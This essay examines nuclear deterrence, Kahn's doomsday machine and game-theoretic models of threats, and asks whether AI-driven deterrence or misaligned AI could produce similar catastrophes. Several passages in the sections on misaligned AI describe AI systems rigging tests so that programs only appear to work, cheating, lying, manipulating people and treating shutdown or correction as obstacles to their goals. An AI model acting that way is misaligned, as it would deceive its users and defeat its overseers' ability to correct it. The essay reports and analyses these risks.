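# Doomsday weapons built for deterrence, and whether AI could repeat the pattern

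## Deterrence, second strikes and what counts as a doomsday capability

Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation severe enough that attacking would not be worthwhile. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it for most of the Cold War, and nine states own nuclear weapons today. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated count from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the world's stock at about 70,300 warheads at its 1986 peak and roughly 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. About 2,100 of the remaining warheads are on high alert, ready for use at short notice.

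Few of the people who built these arsenals wanted a nuclear war, but their governments spent decades building weapons that could have destroyed their own countries and perhaps everyone else. "No sane citizen, political leader or nation wants thermonuclear war," said Robert McNamara (1967), then US Secretary of Defense, in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, and he added that "merely not wanting it is not enough". In June of that year, according to the National Security Archive (2021), he spoke of the "insane road" that both sides were following. By his own figures, the American forces on alert in 1967 carried more than 2,200 weapons, with an average yield above a megaton (a million tons of TNT). He estimated that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. Some of the surplus was insurance, since nobody could know how many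 weapons would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets.

A doomsday capability is any means of killing a large share of humanity or ending civilisation, whether or not its owner wants to use it. McNamara set a lower threshold, which was enough force to leave an attacking country no longer viable as a twentieth-century society. A force of that size might leave most of the world intact. The strategist Herman Kahn imagined the extreme case, a "doomsday machine" that destroys the world automatically if anyone attacks its owner. Judging where the real arsenals fell between these two points requires evidence about fire, fallout and climate, and their owners' intentions hardly matter.

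### What a deterrent has to do

A threat's power to deter depends on its credibility, the degree to which an opponent believes that the threatener can and will carry it out. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1964) gives the example of an American secretary of state who announced that the United States would "fight" for its rights in Berlin. The statement could deter Moscow only so far as Moscow believed it. The opponent need not be certain of a response, but must think that one *might* come. Nuclear threats have a particular weakness. Once the attack has come, the threat has already failed, and carrying it out will not bring back the dead. An opponent who realizes this may wonder whether the victim would retaliate.

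The victim must also be able to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, which is called a second-strike capability. The submarines that McNamara described in 1967, most of which were hidden under the sea at any moment, gave the United States this capability. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), written at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, made the classic argument that it is hard to get. The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter anyone but a madman, even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter assumed that the bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater. He calculated that each would still have only about one chance in a million of surviving an attack of that size, so they would provide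 almost no deterrent.

Wohlstetter listed six things a retaliatory force must do: run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, penetrate the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy describes ways to make an opponent's force fail at one of these tasks, or to keep one's own force from failing.

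A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be launched. A Soviet salvo timed to hit American missiles while they were still in their silos would have been one. The political scientists Lieber and Press call such an attack "a disarming blow". A state that could destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons this way would have what McNamara called a first-strike capability, meaning that it could attack and escape retaliation. Counterforce strikes do not always come first, though. Lieber and Press's report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recommends them as retaliation against a regional adversary that has used some of its nuclear weapons, to destroy those it has left.

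Planners can have humane reasons for aiming at weapons. McNamara (1962), in his *"No Cities" Speech*, proposed that if Moscow attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the United States should aim at Soviet military forces and spare the civilian population. But missiles accurate enough to spare cities by hitting silos look to the other side much like missiles for a disarming first strike. In a later draft memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara read the Soviet Union's new hardened and dispersed silos as a sign that it wanted to protect its missiles from an American first strike, and he advised that American planning should take such interactions into account.

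A decapitation strike is meant to kill or cut off the leaders who could order retaliation. For instance, an attacker could fire a missile at Washington from a submarine close offshore, hoping to kill the president before he could give an order. Surviving missiles are of little use if no valid order reaches the crews.

This is why nuclear command and control matters. It comprises the people, procedures and equipment through which a state orders, releases or withholds its nuclear weapons. The American version consists of perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). One of them is the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 from which the president could run a war if every command centre on the ground were lost. Nuclear command and control has two conflicting jobs, since it must get an authorised order through during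 a nuclear attack and prevent any launch without one.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces an American nuclear launch order from the president to the missile crews. Only the president can give the order, and he proves his identity with a code card. A command centre at the Pentagon turns his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Land-based missiles could fire as little as two minutes after their crews receive it. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, and two crews' votes are enough to launch, even if the other three refuse. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

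That speed allows another way to save missiles from a counterforce strike. Launch on warning means firing in retaliation when sensors show an attack in flight, before the warheads land. A president who ordered a launch because satellites had detected the heat of several hundred Russian rocket engines would be launching on warning. The missiles survive because they have left their silos. The drawback is the risk of false alarms and accidents, which Wohlstetter had listed under his peacetime hurdle. Experts whom Knight-Boyle cites estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to weigh his options. Ground radars are meant to check the satellite warnings, but they might detect a missile only about ten minutes after its launch, and a president under that pressure could decide before then. He could also wait and absorb the attack, which is easier if he trusts his second strike.

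Mutual assured destruction exists when two states can each absorb a first strike and still destroy the other. In the 1970s, for example, neither superpower could have attacked the other's cities without losing its own. The National Security Archive quotes the scientist Paul Doty, who in 1967 called mutual deterrence an "unpleasant code by which to live" but thought that it had worked. Lieber and Press accept that there was a stalemate in the later decades of the Cold War, but argue that accurate modern weapons have undermined it. Under mutual deterrence, even a shield against missiles would weaken the other side's deterrent, because it would stop a retaliatory strike. McNamara made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in June 1967, and Kosygin was bemused.

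### Capability, commitment and desire

A state's arsenal does not by itself show what its leaders want. A state may have a doomsday capability without having committed itself in advance to using it if some condition arises. It may also make that commitment, through a private resolve, a public promise, a standing order or a machine, without its leaders wanting the capability used.

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) examines the gap between commitment and desire. The philosopher Kavka describes a superpower, "nation N", which believes that only the threat of nuclear retaliation can prevent an attack by its rival. N believes it must really intend to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. But N knows that if it were attacked, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough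 fallout to the atmosphere to end the human race.

Kavka argues that deterrent intentions differ from ordinary ones. Normally a person who intends to do something wants to do it, or wants something it will bring about. N wants to *have* the intention to retaliate because having it prevents the attack, and if it succeeds, N never has to act on it. N's leaders can therefore intend to retaliate with, as he puts it, "no desire at all" to do so. But they do accept some risk that they will eventually go through with it, so on his account leaders can knowingly risk causing a catastrophe they abhor.

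Philosophers have argued about nuclear deterrence mainly as a question of ethics. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan describes the most familiar moral objection, which is that deterrence involves a conditional intention to use the weapons immorally, and that such an intention is wrong even if nobody acts on it. He thinks there are strong moral arguments against deterrence, but that this is not one of them. Kavka also finds the objection inconclusive, because it ignores the attacks that the intention prevents. Whether the intention would be carried out matters more to how catastrophes happen than whether it is immoral.

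There is some reason to doubt that it would. Kavka thinks that bluffing is usually promising and that situations exactly like N's are rare. A leader who bluffs has the capability but neither the commitment nor the desire to use it. Even a sincere intention binds a leader fairly weakly. Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions*, holds that forming an intention for the future commits a person in certain ways, but he grants that people can change their minds. Kavka goes further and argues that a rational and moral agent in N's position could not form the intention at all, since he would know all along that he had conclusive reasons not to act on it. If Kavka is right, a decent government that wants its threat to hold has a motive to make the commitment depend on something other than its own judgement on the day.

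The United States did something like this. Knight-Boyle describes standing orders, code-named Furtherance and in force from 1957 to 1968, that provided for an automatic "full nuclear response" if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the country. The orders targeted both the Soviet Union and China, so it appears that either country could have been struck for an attack by the other. In October 1968 President Johnson discussed the orders with his senior security advisers. Every adviser present recommended significant changes, and he made them.

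### Omnicidal actors and misaligned machines

Many discussions of catastrophe start instead with who would want to cause one. An omnicidal actor is a person, group or state that wants to kill everyone or nearly everyone, such as a sect that believes it has a duty to end the human race. Torres (2016), *Who would destroy the world?*, asks who would do this if they had the means, including by accident. Torres (2023), *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, adds a question from the researcher Luke Kemp: if a global catastrophe had happened, who would be most responsible? Torres wants to keep both questions. Their answers can be quite different, because omnicidal actors mostly lack the means and the governments that have had the most destructive weapons have mostly wanted to survive.

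An AI system might also have aims of its own. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Paul Christiano described intent alignment as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". An aligned system can still misunderstand an instruction or lack the knowledge to carry it out well. The instruction can also be unwise, so an AI that faithfully maintains a nuclear threat for a frightened government is aligned in this sense. A misaligned system pursues aims its operators did not intend. For example, when asked to repair a program, it might rig the tests so that the program only appears to work.

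Can a catastrophe happen when every human wants to avoid it and every machine works as designed? This would be a structural risk, one that comes from the incentives between actors rather than from one actor's malice or one machine's fault. Wanting to avoid a catastrophe here means preferring that it not happen, not refusing to run any risk of it, because Kavka's nation N runs such a risk deliberately. The condition on machines is harder to define. A broken warning computer fails it, but a warning satellite that raises false alarms at the rate its designers expected arguably does not.

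Deterrence could in principle fail by mistake if a state had a commitment like Furtherance and wrongly believed that an attack had begun. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a paper on McNamara's thinking, provides for a similar case, in which deterrence fails "by accident or miscalculation". It is much harder to say how likely such a failure was with nuclear weapons, or whether AI would make one more likely.

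## The case that misaligned AI is the main danger because few people want catastrophe

Some prominent AI safety researchers think the main danger comes from AI systems that escape their developers' control. *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a very bleak version of this view. It argues that if researchers build superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities) with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The institute's research leaders put the chance above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

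MIRI's reasoning starts from how developers make AI. They train a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, so the goals it ends up with may match the intended ones only roughly. Natural selection, for example, favoured humans who left descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat that now draws them to junk food. A capable system with the wrong goal would still pursue it persistently, much as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so people who tried to correct the system would be obstacles to its goal.

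Paul Christiano was less pessimistic on AXRP in 2021. He guessed that failure to align AI makes humanity's future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance of success. He compared misaligned systems to bad employees, in a society where they outnumber humans ten to one. He also expected that, by default, AI would be running most of the militaries that mattered. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin reports that Christiano was more alarmed in the 2026 Hinton Lectures, where he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people.

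None of this depends on how many people want a catastrophe. In fact MIRI thinks developers are so far from being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence that a wicked operator could direct one no better than a kind operator could. The rarity of such people matters for a further claim, which is that aligning AI would be nearly *enough* to keep humanity safe. Pieced together from alignment researchers and from scholars of terrorism, the argument for that claim goes roughly like this:

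1. Almost nobody wants a global catastrophe.
2. The few who do have lacked the means to cause one.
3. States and large firms will run the most powerful AI, and they want to survive.
4. So if AI did what its operators wanted, most of the extinction risk would go.

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, illustrates the appeal of this argument with two imaginary worlds. The first has many technologies that could wipe out its peaceful, compassionate inhabitants. The second has only one such technology but is more dangerous because its inhabitants are warlike. If people in our world resemble those in the first, humanity has survived its nuclear weapons partly because the people who own them want to live. A misaligned superintelligence would remove that protection, since it could have the capabilities of a state without any stake in human survival. Torres lists superintelligence among the agents that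 might destroy the world, and agrees with the experts who consider it the greatest long-term threat.

### Who would press the button

Torres asks who would want to destroy the world in a future where everyone on Earth can reach a "doomsday button". Anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead too. This rules out states and political terrorists. Neither North Korea nor al-Qaeda is suicidal, Torres argues, and both want to change humanity rather than destroy it. Even suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots die so that their group will live.

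That leaves some religious terrorists, some radical environmentalists, and "idiosyncratic" individuals with private grudges. Torres thinks that the two teenagers behind the 1999 Columbine school massacre would plausibly have pressed the button. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and wanted people to stop having children, would probably have pressed one that sterilised everyone. All three are dead, so these are guesses. The evidence on groups is somewhat firmer. Some sects have wanted to destroy the world and others have killed themselves, as 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult did in 1997, but Torres found no notable group that combined the two.

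In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) think that among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. But one person would find this much harder to do than a group would, and the members of a group usually need to share an ideology. They expect few ideologies to lead a group that far, and describe three of the most plausible: the belief that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a better one, extreme environmentalism, and a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the doctrine that morality is about minimising suffering. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the last of these.

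The main historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that Aum must bring on the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After he failed to win a seat in Japan's parliament, the cult turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for making earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. Kallenborn and Ackerman count thirteen dead and thousands injured, while Torres counts twelve dead. The attack did not come close to starting a world war. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambition of such groups has far exceeded their capability.

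Aum is a weaker example of the wish to kill everyone. By Torres's account, its members expected a Third World War that they would survive, along with people who had "great karma". Aum wanted a catastrophe it could live through, so it fails the strict test of being both suicidal and omnicidal. The doomsday button, as Torres defines it, would not have suited its purposes. But the test is too narrow, because someone might want a catastrophe, such as a war that killed half of humanity, without wanting to die.

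Kallenborn and Ackerman distinguish three ways in which terrorists could threaten humanity's survival. In an existential attack, they try to destroy humanity or civilisation, either directly or by provoking others to do it. In an existential spoiler, they sabotage protection against another danger. A sympathiser inside NASA, for example, might sabotage a mission to deflect an asteroid. Terrorists could also cause systemic harm without aiming to destroy humanity, for instance if a government hunting for them after a major attack hastily removed the safeguards from a superintelligent AI. An existential attack would require extraordinary capability. Sabotage and systemic harm might require only modest means, but they would cause extinction only in very specific circumstances, such as when a large asteroid was already on its way. They judge the overall likelihood "extremely low", at least in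 the near to medium term.

They admit that the evidence is thin. Nobody can study a successful case, and the attempts that failed may not resemble one that would succeed. They also warn that AI and other advances could lower the barriers considerably. Windows on Theory's more recent *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons remain very rare, partly because attackers need materials, manufacturing and distribution as well as knowledge. But openly available AI models keep improving, so developers will not always be able to keep the knowledge from people who want it, and models that refuse dangerous questions mainly "buy time". The claim that omnicidal people lack the means therefore fits the past well but is less certain to hold in the future.

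Nuclear weapons are a special case because, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman, terrorists could not plausibly obtain enough of them to threaten humanity and would have to set off a war between states by hacking or deception. One of their worries is "Dead Hand" systems, which are meant to ensure retaliation after an enemy has destroyed a country's leadership. Even a group that wanted to kill everyone would therefore depend on arsenals that governments had built for other reasons.

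### How much of the risk alignment would remove

*The map of agents which may create x-risks*, an online catalogue, lists superpowers among the agents that already have the technology to destroy humanity, and the Islamic State among those that are willing but lack the technology. Kallenborn and Ackerman say that whether terrorists could get powerful AI depends on what superintelligence requires. They would struggle to acquire a massive data centre, although a radicalised employee might get access to one, but would have a much easier time if all it takes is a laptop and a connection to the cloud.

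*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* warned that bad actors will gravitate to the most vulnerable model, and that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model". Models that anyone could download already beat the best systems of a year or two before. A decent reply is that defenders will have AI too. Windows on Theory argues that if intelligence scales with computing power, and responsible actors hold most of that power and use it wisely, many contests will favour defence. So the argument can survive some leakage of dangerous AI, provided that the leading systems stay in responsible hands and can protect everyone else.

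The conclusion that perfect alignment would remove most of the risk is harder to support. Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, draws on a 2019 survey that asked researchers to divide the risk among several scenarios. The median answers gave about 40% of the probability to war, misuse and "other", which would leave about 60% for scenarios in which AI itself is the problem. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 out of 7. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay addressed to the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates a 12% chance of an existential catastrophe related to artificial general intelligence and attributes half of it to causes other than loss of control. On these numbers, perfect alignment would remove roughly 50 to 60% of the risk, which is a lot but barely counts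 as "most".

MIRI's figure of over 90% supports this case less than it appears to, because it is an estimate for a world in which alignment has probably failed. We can infer almost nothing from it about how dangerous a world of well-aligned superintelligence would be. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power such systems confer, whether or not they go rogue. Christiano also allowed for other disasters. He told AXRP that if AI sped up history, a nuclear war might look from outside as though "our crazy AI started a nuclear war", when it was really a failure of coordination in a civilisation largely run by AI. He asked whether nuclear war should count as a risk of the industrial revolution, and thought it would be reasonable to count it that way.

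### Where a deterrent that goes off would fall

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort possible omnicides into five categories by who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody (unintentional omnicide), states, institutions, individuals or AI. They say these categories cover every possible case, and they avoid overlaps by putting each case in the first category that fits.

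Each category has a story. In the unintentional one, robots take over the economy, solar panels become more profitable than crops, and most people starve. In the institutional one, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen, hoping to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails. In the one about individuals, terrorists rehearse the end of humanity in simulated worlds until they can bring it about in the real one. In the last, AI systems that run the economy find that they no longer need people and harvest them for materials. The terrorists are the only humans in these stories who set out to destroy humanity.

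The story about states comes closest to deterrence. Countries come to depend less on trade with one another, grow more suspicious, and hand control of their drone fleets to AI. Leaders who want to look tough write "red lines" into the software, and when an opponent crosses one, the drones attack immediately. Each response crosses a more serious red line set by the other side. Leaders who try to reverse the process look weak at home, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead. None of the leaders want this outcome, and the AI follows their policies throughout.

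Critch and Tsimerman nevertheless classify it as *intentional* omnicide. They borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer who kills bystanders along with the intended victim has murdered them all. Under this rule, a state whose nuclear deterrent went off would normally have committed intentional omnicide. Its government would mean to kill people in the attacking country, and deaths from fallout elsewhere would count as intentional too.

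Automated retaliation is harder to classify. Suppose leaders set up a machine to retaliate if their country is attacked, and a false alarm sets it off. They intended to kill only if attacked, and no attack had occurred. The killing could count as intentional because of their earlier intention, which fits the drone story, or as unintentional because nobody intended to kill anyone that day. The first reading seems closer to what Critch and Tsimerman have in mind, but their rule does not settle the question.

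Torres and Martin would classify the same event differently. Torres divides catastrophes into terror, which someone causes on purpose, and error, and a deterrent that destroyed the world against its owner's wishes would be an error. One of Torres's examples is a state that wants power and misjudges how many nuclear missiles it can use before the resulting nuclear winter causes extinction. Martin counts as misuse any catastrophe that comes mainly from human decisions about AI, including a war in which states use aligned systems. He ranks war as the biggest threat of this kind, though he bases his scores on "initial intuition and judgement".

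So the same launch could be intentional, an error or misuse, and none of these labels requires an omnicidal actor. The leaders of Kavka's nation N would never press Torres's button, yet they own the weapons and sincerely intend to retaliate with them. Torres also thinks that far more agents might destroy the world by accident than on purpose, which is hard to reconcile with using the rarity of omnicidal people to judge the total risk.

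The argument is weakest where it infers, in a step its supporters rarely spell out, that because no one wants a catastrophe, no one will build the means of causing one and commit to using it. The evidence on cults and lone killers supports the premise fairly well, at least for extinction, but it cannot support the inference because it concerns people who would choose catastrophe for its own sake. A government that dreads nuclear war may still think that threatening one is the best way to avoid it.

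## The case that deterrence leads ordinary states to build doomsday weapons

Retaliating after a nuclear attack gains nothing, so threats to do it are hard to believe. Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence might therefore build more dangerous weapons than they would like. John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), a collection of extracts from the strategist's books, reprints Kahn's remark that a nation "does not destroy itself in cold blood". Kahn expected that a president who calmed down long enough to think might prefer to save what was left.

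Threats on behalf of allies are even harder to believe. In *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recall that the French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris". They also describe a long dispute over whether nuclear threats achieve anything outside self-defence. The sceptics Sechser and Fuhrmann found little evidence that they do, and explain this by how hard offensive nuclear threats are to believe. Both sides mostly accept that the threat to answer an all-out nuclear attack does deter, since retaliation would be likely. The credibility problem is therefore mildest for the threat that matters most, but a state that fears for its survival may still want retaliation to be more certain.

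### Ways of giving up control

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each would rather lose than crash, so each has reason to doubt that the other will keep going straight. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window removes the other's doubt, because he can no longer swerve. This works only if the other driver sees it in time and can still swerve himself.

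The economist Thomas Schelling applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear strategy in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) argued that a threat is more believable if the threatener will have no real choice about carrying it out. He gave the example of the American troops in Europe, whose acknowledged purpose was to act as a "trip wire". Any war there would involve them, and therefore the United States, whatever American leaders wanted by then.

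A government can also delegate launch authority to military commanders, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Commanders can then retaliate even if the leaders are dead, and they may be less put off than a president by the likely consequences. A machine will launch however ruinous the consequences, unless someone has programmed it to weigh them. A state might therefore automate a threat that it would hesitate to carry out itself. Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments give this idea some support, though not consistently.

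Schelling also saw a use for threats that stop short of full commitment. He thought a state must usually threaten that it *will* act, because saying that it *may* act admits that it is free not to. The exception is what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener does not fully control the outcome. For example, Soviet pressure on Berlin might lead both sides to put their nuclear forces on alert. Officers would be tense and short of time, and each side would know that the other might strike first. A false alarm or a panicking commander could then start a war that neither government had chosen. If Soviet leaders understood this, they might hold back even if they did not believe that an American president would deliberately start a nuclear war over Berlin.

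Defying this kind of threat does not discredit it. A government that caused a crisis and came through unharmed would have little reason to think the next one would be safer, just as someone who survives a round of Russian roulette should not conclude that the game is harmless.

But the danger has to be real. Schelling imagined a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver cannot make this threat without starting to carry it out, and the car may crash before the hitchhiker has understood him. States that practise this kind of deterrence run the same risk. Schelling suggested that the side losing a limited war might aim to keep the risk of all-out war "within moderate limits above zero" rather than remove it. So two governments that both want to avoid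 a nuclear war can each have a reason to make one slightly more likely.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn imagined a complete surrender of control to a machine. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), an abridged reprint of part of his *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), describes a device that would cost perhaps $10 billion and whose only function would be to destroy all human life. It would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. The computer would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil.

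Kahn wanted a deterrent to have six features, which John Wohlstetter lists as frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. Judged by Kahn's description, the machine does very well on most of them:

| Feature | How the machine does |
|---|---|
| Frightening | As well as anything could, since it kills everyone, including the attackers |
| Inexorable | Very well: an attacker cannot reach it or cut off its orders |
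| Persuasive | Very well, provided the rival knows of it: nobody has to guess what a president would do |
| Cheap | Well for what it does, though $10 billion is still a large sum |
| Non-accident-prone | Fairly well, if its programmers make no mistakes |
| Controllable | It fails completely |

The device would be cheap because its owner wouldn't have to send warheads halfway round the world. Daniel Ellsberg, a colleague of Kahn's at RAND, recalls in a book excerpted by Consortium News that it could stay in its owner's country or in the ocean. Kahn also credits the machine with "minimizing the probability of accidents or miscalculations", in a passage collected in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*. A force that launches on warning relies on a few dots on a radar screen, which are much easier to mistake for something else than the five nuclear explosions that would trigger this device. But Kahn made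 an exception for coding errors, and a single one would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Kahn still called the machine "totally unsatisfactory". If it failed, it would kill "too many people" and kill them "too automatically", with no chance to intervene. He did not think a manual switch would solve the problem, because neither NATO nor the United States would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals that much power over the world. He thought most decision-makers would rather accommodate an enemy to the point of surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy such a machine. Kahn had once been wary of discussing the idea in case some colonel wrote an official requirement for it, but he found that almost everybody rejected it. The exceptions, according to the passages in Quotewise, were some scientists and engineers who cared too much about the single aim of effective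 deterrence.

One of two variations Kahn described, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", would enforce a published criminal code for the Soviet Union by blowing up the world if Moscow broke it. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine with their own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine.

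The "Homicide Pact Machine" was much closer to real policy. It was mutual assured destruction with the added condition that neither side would try to protect its own people by destroying the enemy's weapons. Kahn remarked drily that practical men prefer being killed by the other side to being killed by their own equipment. He thought the pact had many of the doomsday machine's drawbacks in milder form, and that it was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

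Kahn used the doomsday machine to argue against judging weapons by deterrence alone. The Hudson Institute, which he helped found, describes his core aim as making Americans understand that their existing nuclear doctrine was disastrous. If deterrence were the only test of a weapon, the doomsday machine would beat every alternative. Since almost nobody would accept it, there must be other tests, such as how many people would die if deterrence failed, and actual arsenals must be judged by them too.

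### The arithmetic of a threat

A simple condition shows why a frightened state might nevertheless move in the machine's direction. Let *G* be what a rival expects to gain from an attack that goes unpunished, *D* the damage that retaliation would do to it, and *q* the chance, in the rival's own estimate, that retaliation will come. The rival is deterred when

*q* × *D* > *G*.

If *G* is 10 and *D* is 100, *q* has to exceed 0.1. Schelling reached the same result in slightly different notation. He set the rival's payoff at 1 for an unpunished attack and −*X* for a punished one, so punishment makes the rival worse off by 1 + *X*. He showed that the threat works if the chance of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + *X*), which is one in ten when *X* is 9.

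Now suppose the rival becomes capable of a decapitation strike and estimates the chance of retaliation at only 0.05. The expected damage falls to 5, less than the gain of 10, and deterrence fails. The threatened state can restore deterrence by more than doubling *D*, which means a larger arsenal, or by raising *q* back above 0.1, for instance by automating retaliation.

Once an arsenal can destroy the rival's whole society, extra warheads add little to *D*, the damage that the rival's leaders care about, although they may still raise *q* by making it more likely that some survive. Destroying the rest of the world would also add little to *D*. Kahn's machine therefore deters mainly because its response is so certain, and most of the deaths it would cause add almost nothing to deterrence.

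States can also raise *q* without building anything like it. In 1959 RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* recommended dispersing bombers, increasing the number of hardened weapons, and fitting locks that would open only with a code from a responsible command. Schelling made a similar case in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), calling for forces that could survive an attack and so "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". States can reduce *G* too, for example with conventional defences that leave an invader little to win. These options are often expensive and some states cannot afford them, which is one reason a cheap and dangerous deterrent might appeal.

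### Private gain and global loss

A doomsday device can make its owner safer while putting everyone else in much greater danger. In an invented example, a state without the device faces a 2% chance each year of an attack that would destroy it and kill 100 million people. With the device, the chance of an attack falls to 0.5%, but there is also a 0.2% chance of an accident, and either event would kill 5 billion.

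| | Without the device | With the device |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of attack | 2% | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance of accident | 0 | 0.2% |
| Yearly risk to the state | 2% | 0.7% |
| Deaths if disaster comes | 100 million | 5 billion |
| Expected deaths per year | 2 million | 35 million |

The state has cut its own risk by almost two thirds, while expected deaths have risen more than seventeenfold. At these rates, its chance of being destroyed within fifty years would fall from about 64% to about 30%. A government that considered only its own country's survival would have a strong case for building the device, and its leaders could truthfully tell citizens that it made them safer.

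Even if the device never malfunctioned, the remaining 0.5% chance of attack would mean 25 million expected deaths a year. To bring expected deaths below the original 2 million, the combined risk of attack and accident would have to be below 0.04% a year, or once in 2,500 years. But the device makes its owner safer at any combined risk below 2%. Across the wide range between those two figures, it protects its owner while increasing expected deaths worldwide.

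Economists would call the extra deaths abroad an externality, meaning a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision. In the collection by John Wohlstetter, Kahn objects to threatening neutral countries with near annihilation over a quarrel between Washington and Moscow. He writes that perhaps two thirds of humanity do not feel that it is their quarrel but "feel it is their world".

The risk grows if other states follow. Suppose three states each start with a 2% yearly risk of attack, and each builds a device with a 0.7% yearly chance of going off. Any one device would destroy all three states, so each now faces a yearly risk of about 2.1%. All three would be slightly safer if none had a device, but a state that gave up its own while the others kept theirs would face a 2% chance of attack plus 1.4% from the other two devices, or 3.4% in total. With nine such states, the yearly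 risk would be about 6.3%.

### Fear on both sides

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe, and the other responds in kind. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether even two rational players could fall into this trap, each growing more afraid because of what the other fears.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, gave the problem a useful form. A Soviet leader deciding whether to attack compares three outcomes: peace, striking first and being struck first. Striking first may be much worse than peace and still be better than being struck first. There is then some probability of an American attack above which he would rather strike than wait. Ellsberg called this the "critical risk", and it equals

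(peace − striking first) / (peace − being struck first).

If, for illustration, the Soviet leader values peace at 0, striking first at −60 and being struck first at −100, the critical risk is 0.6. He would attack only if he thought the probability of an American attack was higher than that.

Ellsberg then considered a proposal to put American missiles in Europe on fixed, unprotected launchers. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of these missiles on the ground, so they would hardly change the outcome of a Soviet first strike, even though they look like a stronger deterrent. They would make an American first strike much more destructive. If the Soviet payoff for being struck first falls from −100 to −150, the critical risk drops from 0.6 to 0.4, and a weaker suspicion of an American attack is enough to make striking first look sensible. The missiles would also make striking first more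 attractive to Washington, which gives Moscow more reason to suspect an attack. Submarines have the opposite effect because they would survive a first strike. If they lower the Soviet payoff for striking first to −95 while the payoff for being struck first stays at −100, the critical risk rises to 0.95.

Kahn's machine passes this test. A state that attacked the machine's owner would be destroyed, so it would have no reason to strike even if it expected an attack, and the machine does not help its owner win a nuclear war. But the machine still creates the dilemma, because the rival has to live with the risk of accidents and the fear that the owner will start making demands, as in the case of the criminal code. Kahn thought that many people would regard building it as the most provocative thing an opponent could do short of attacking, and that some would find it more provocative than an attack.

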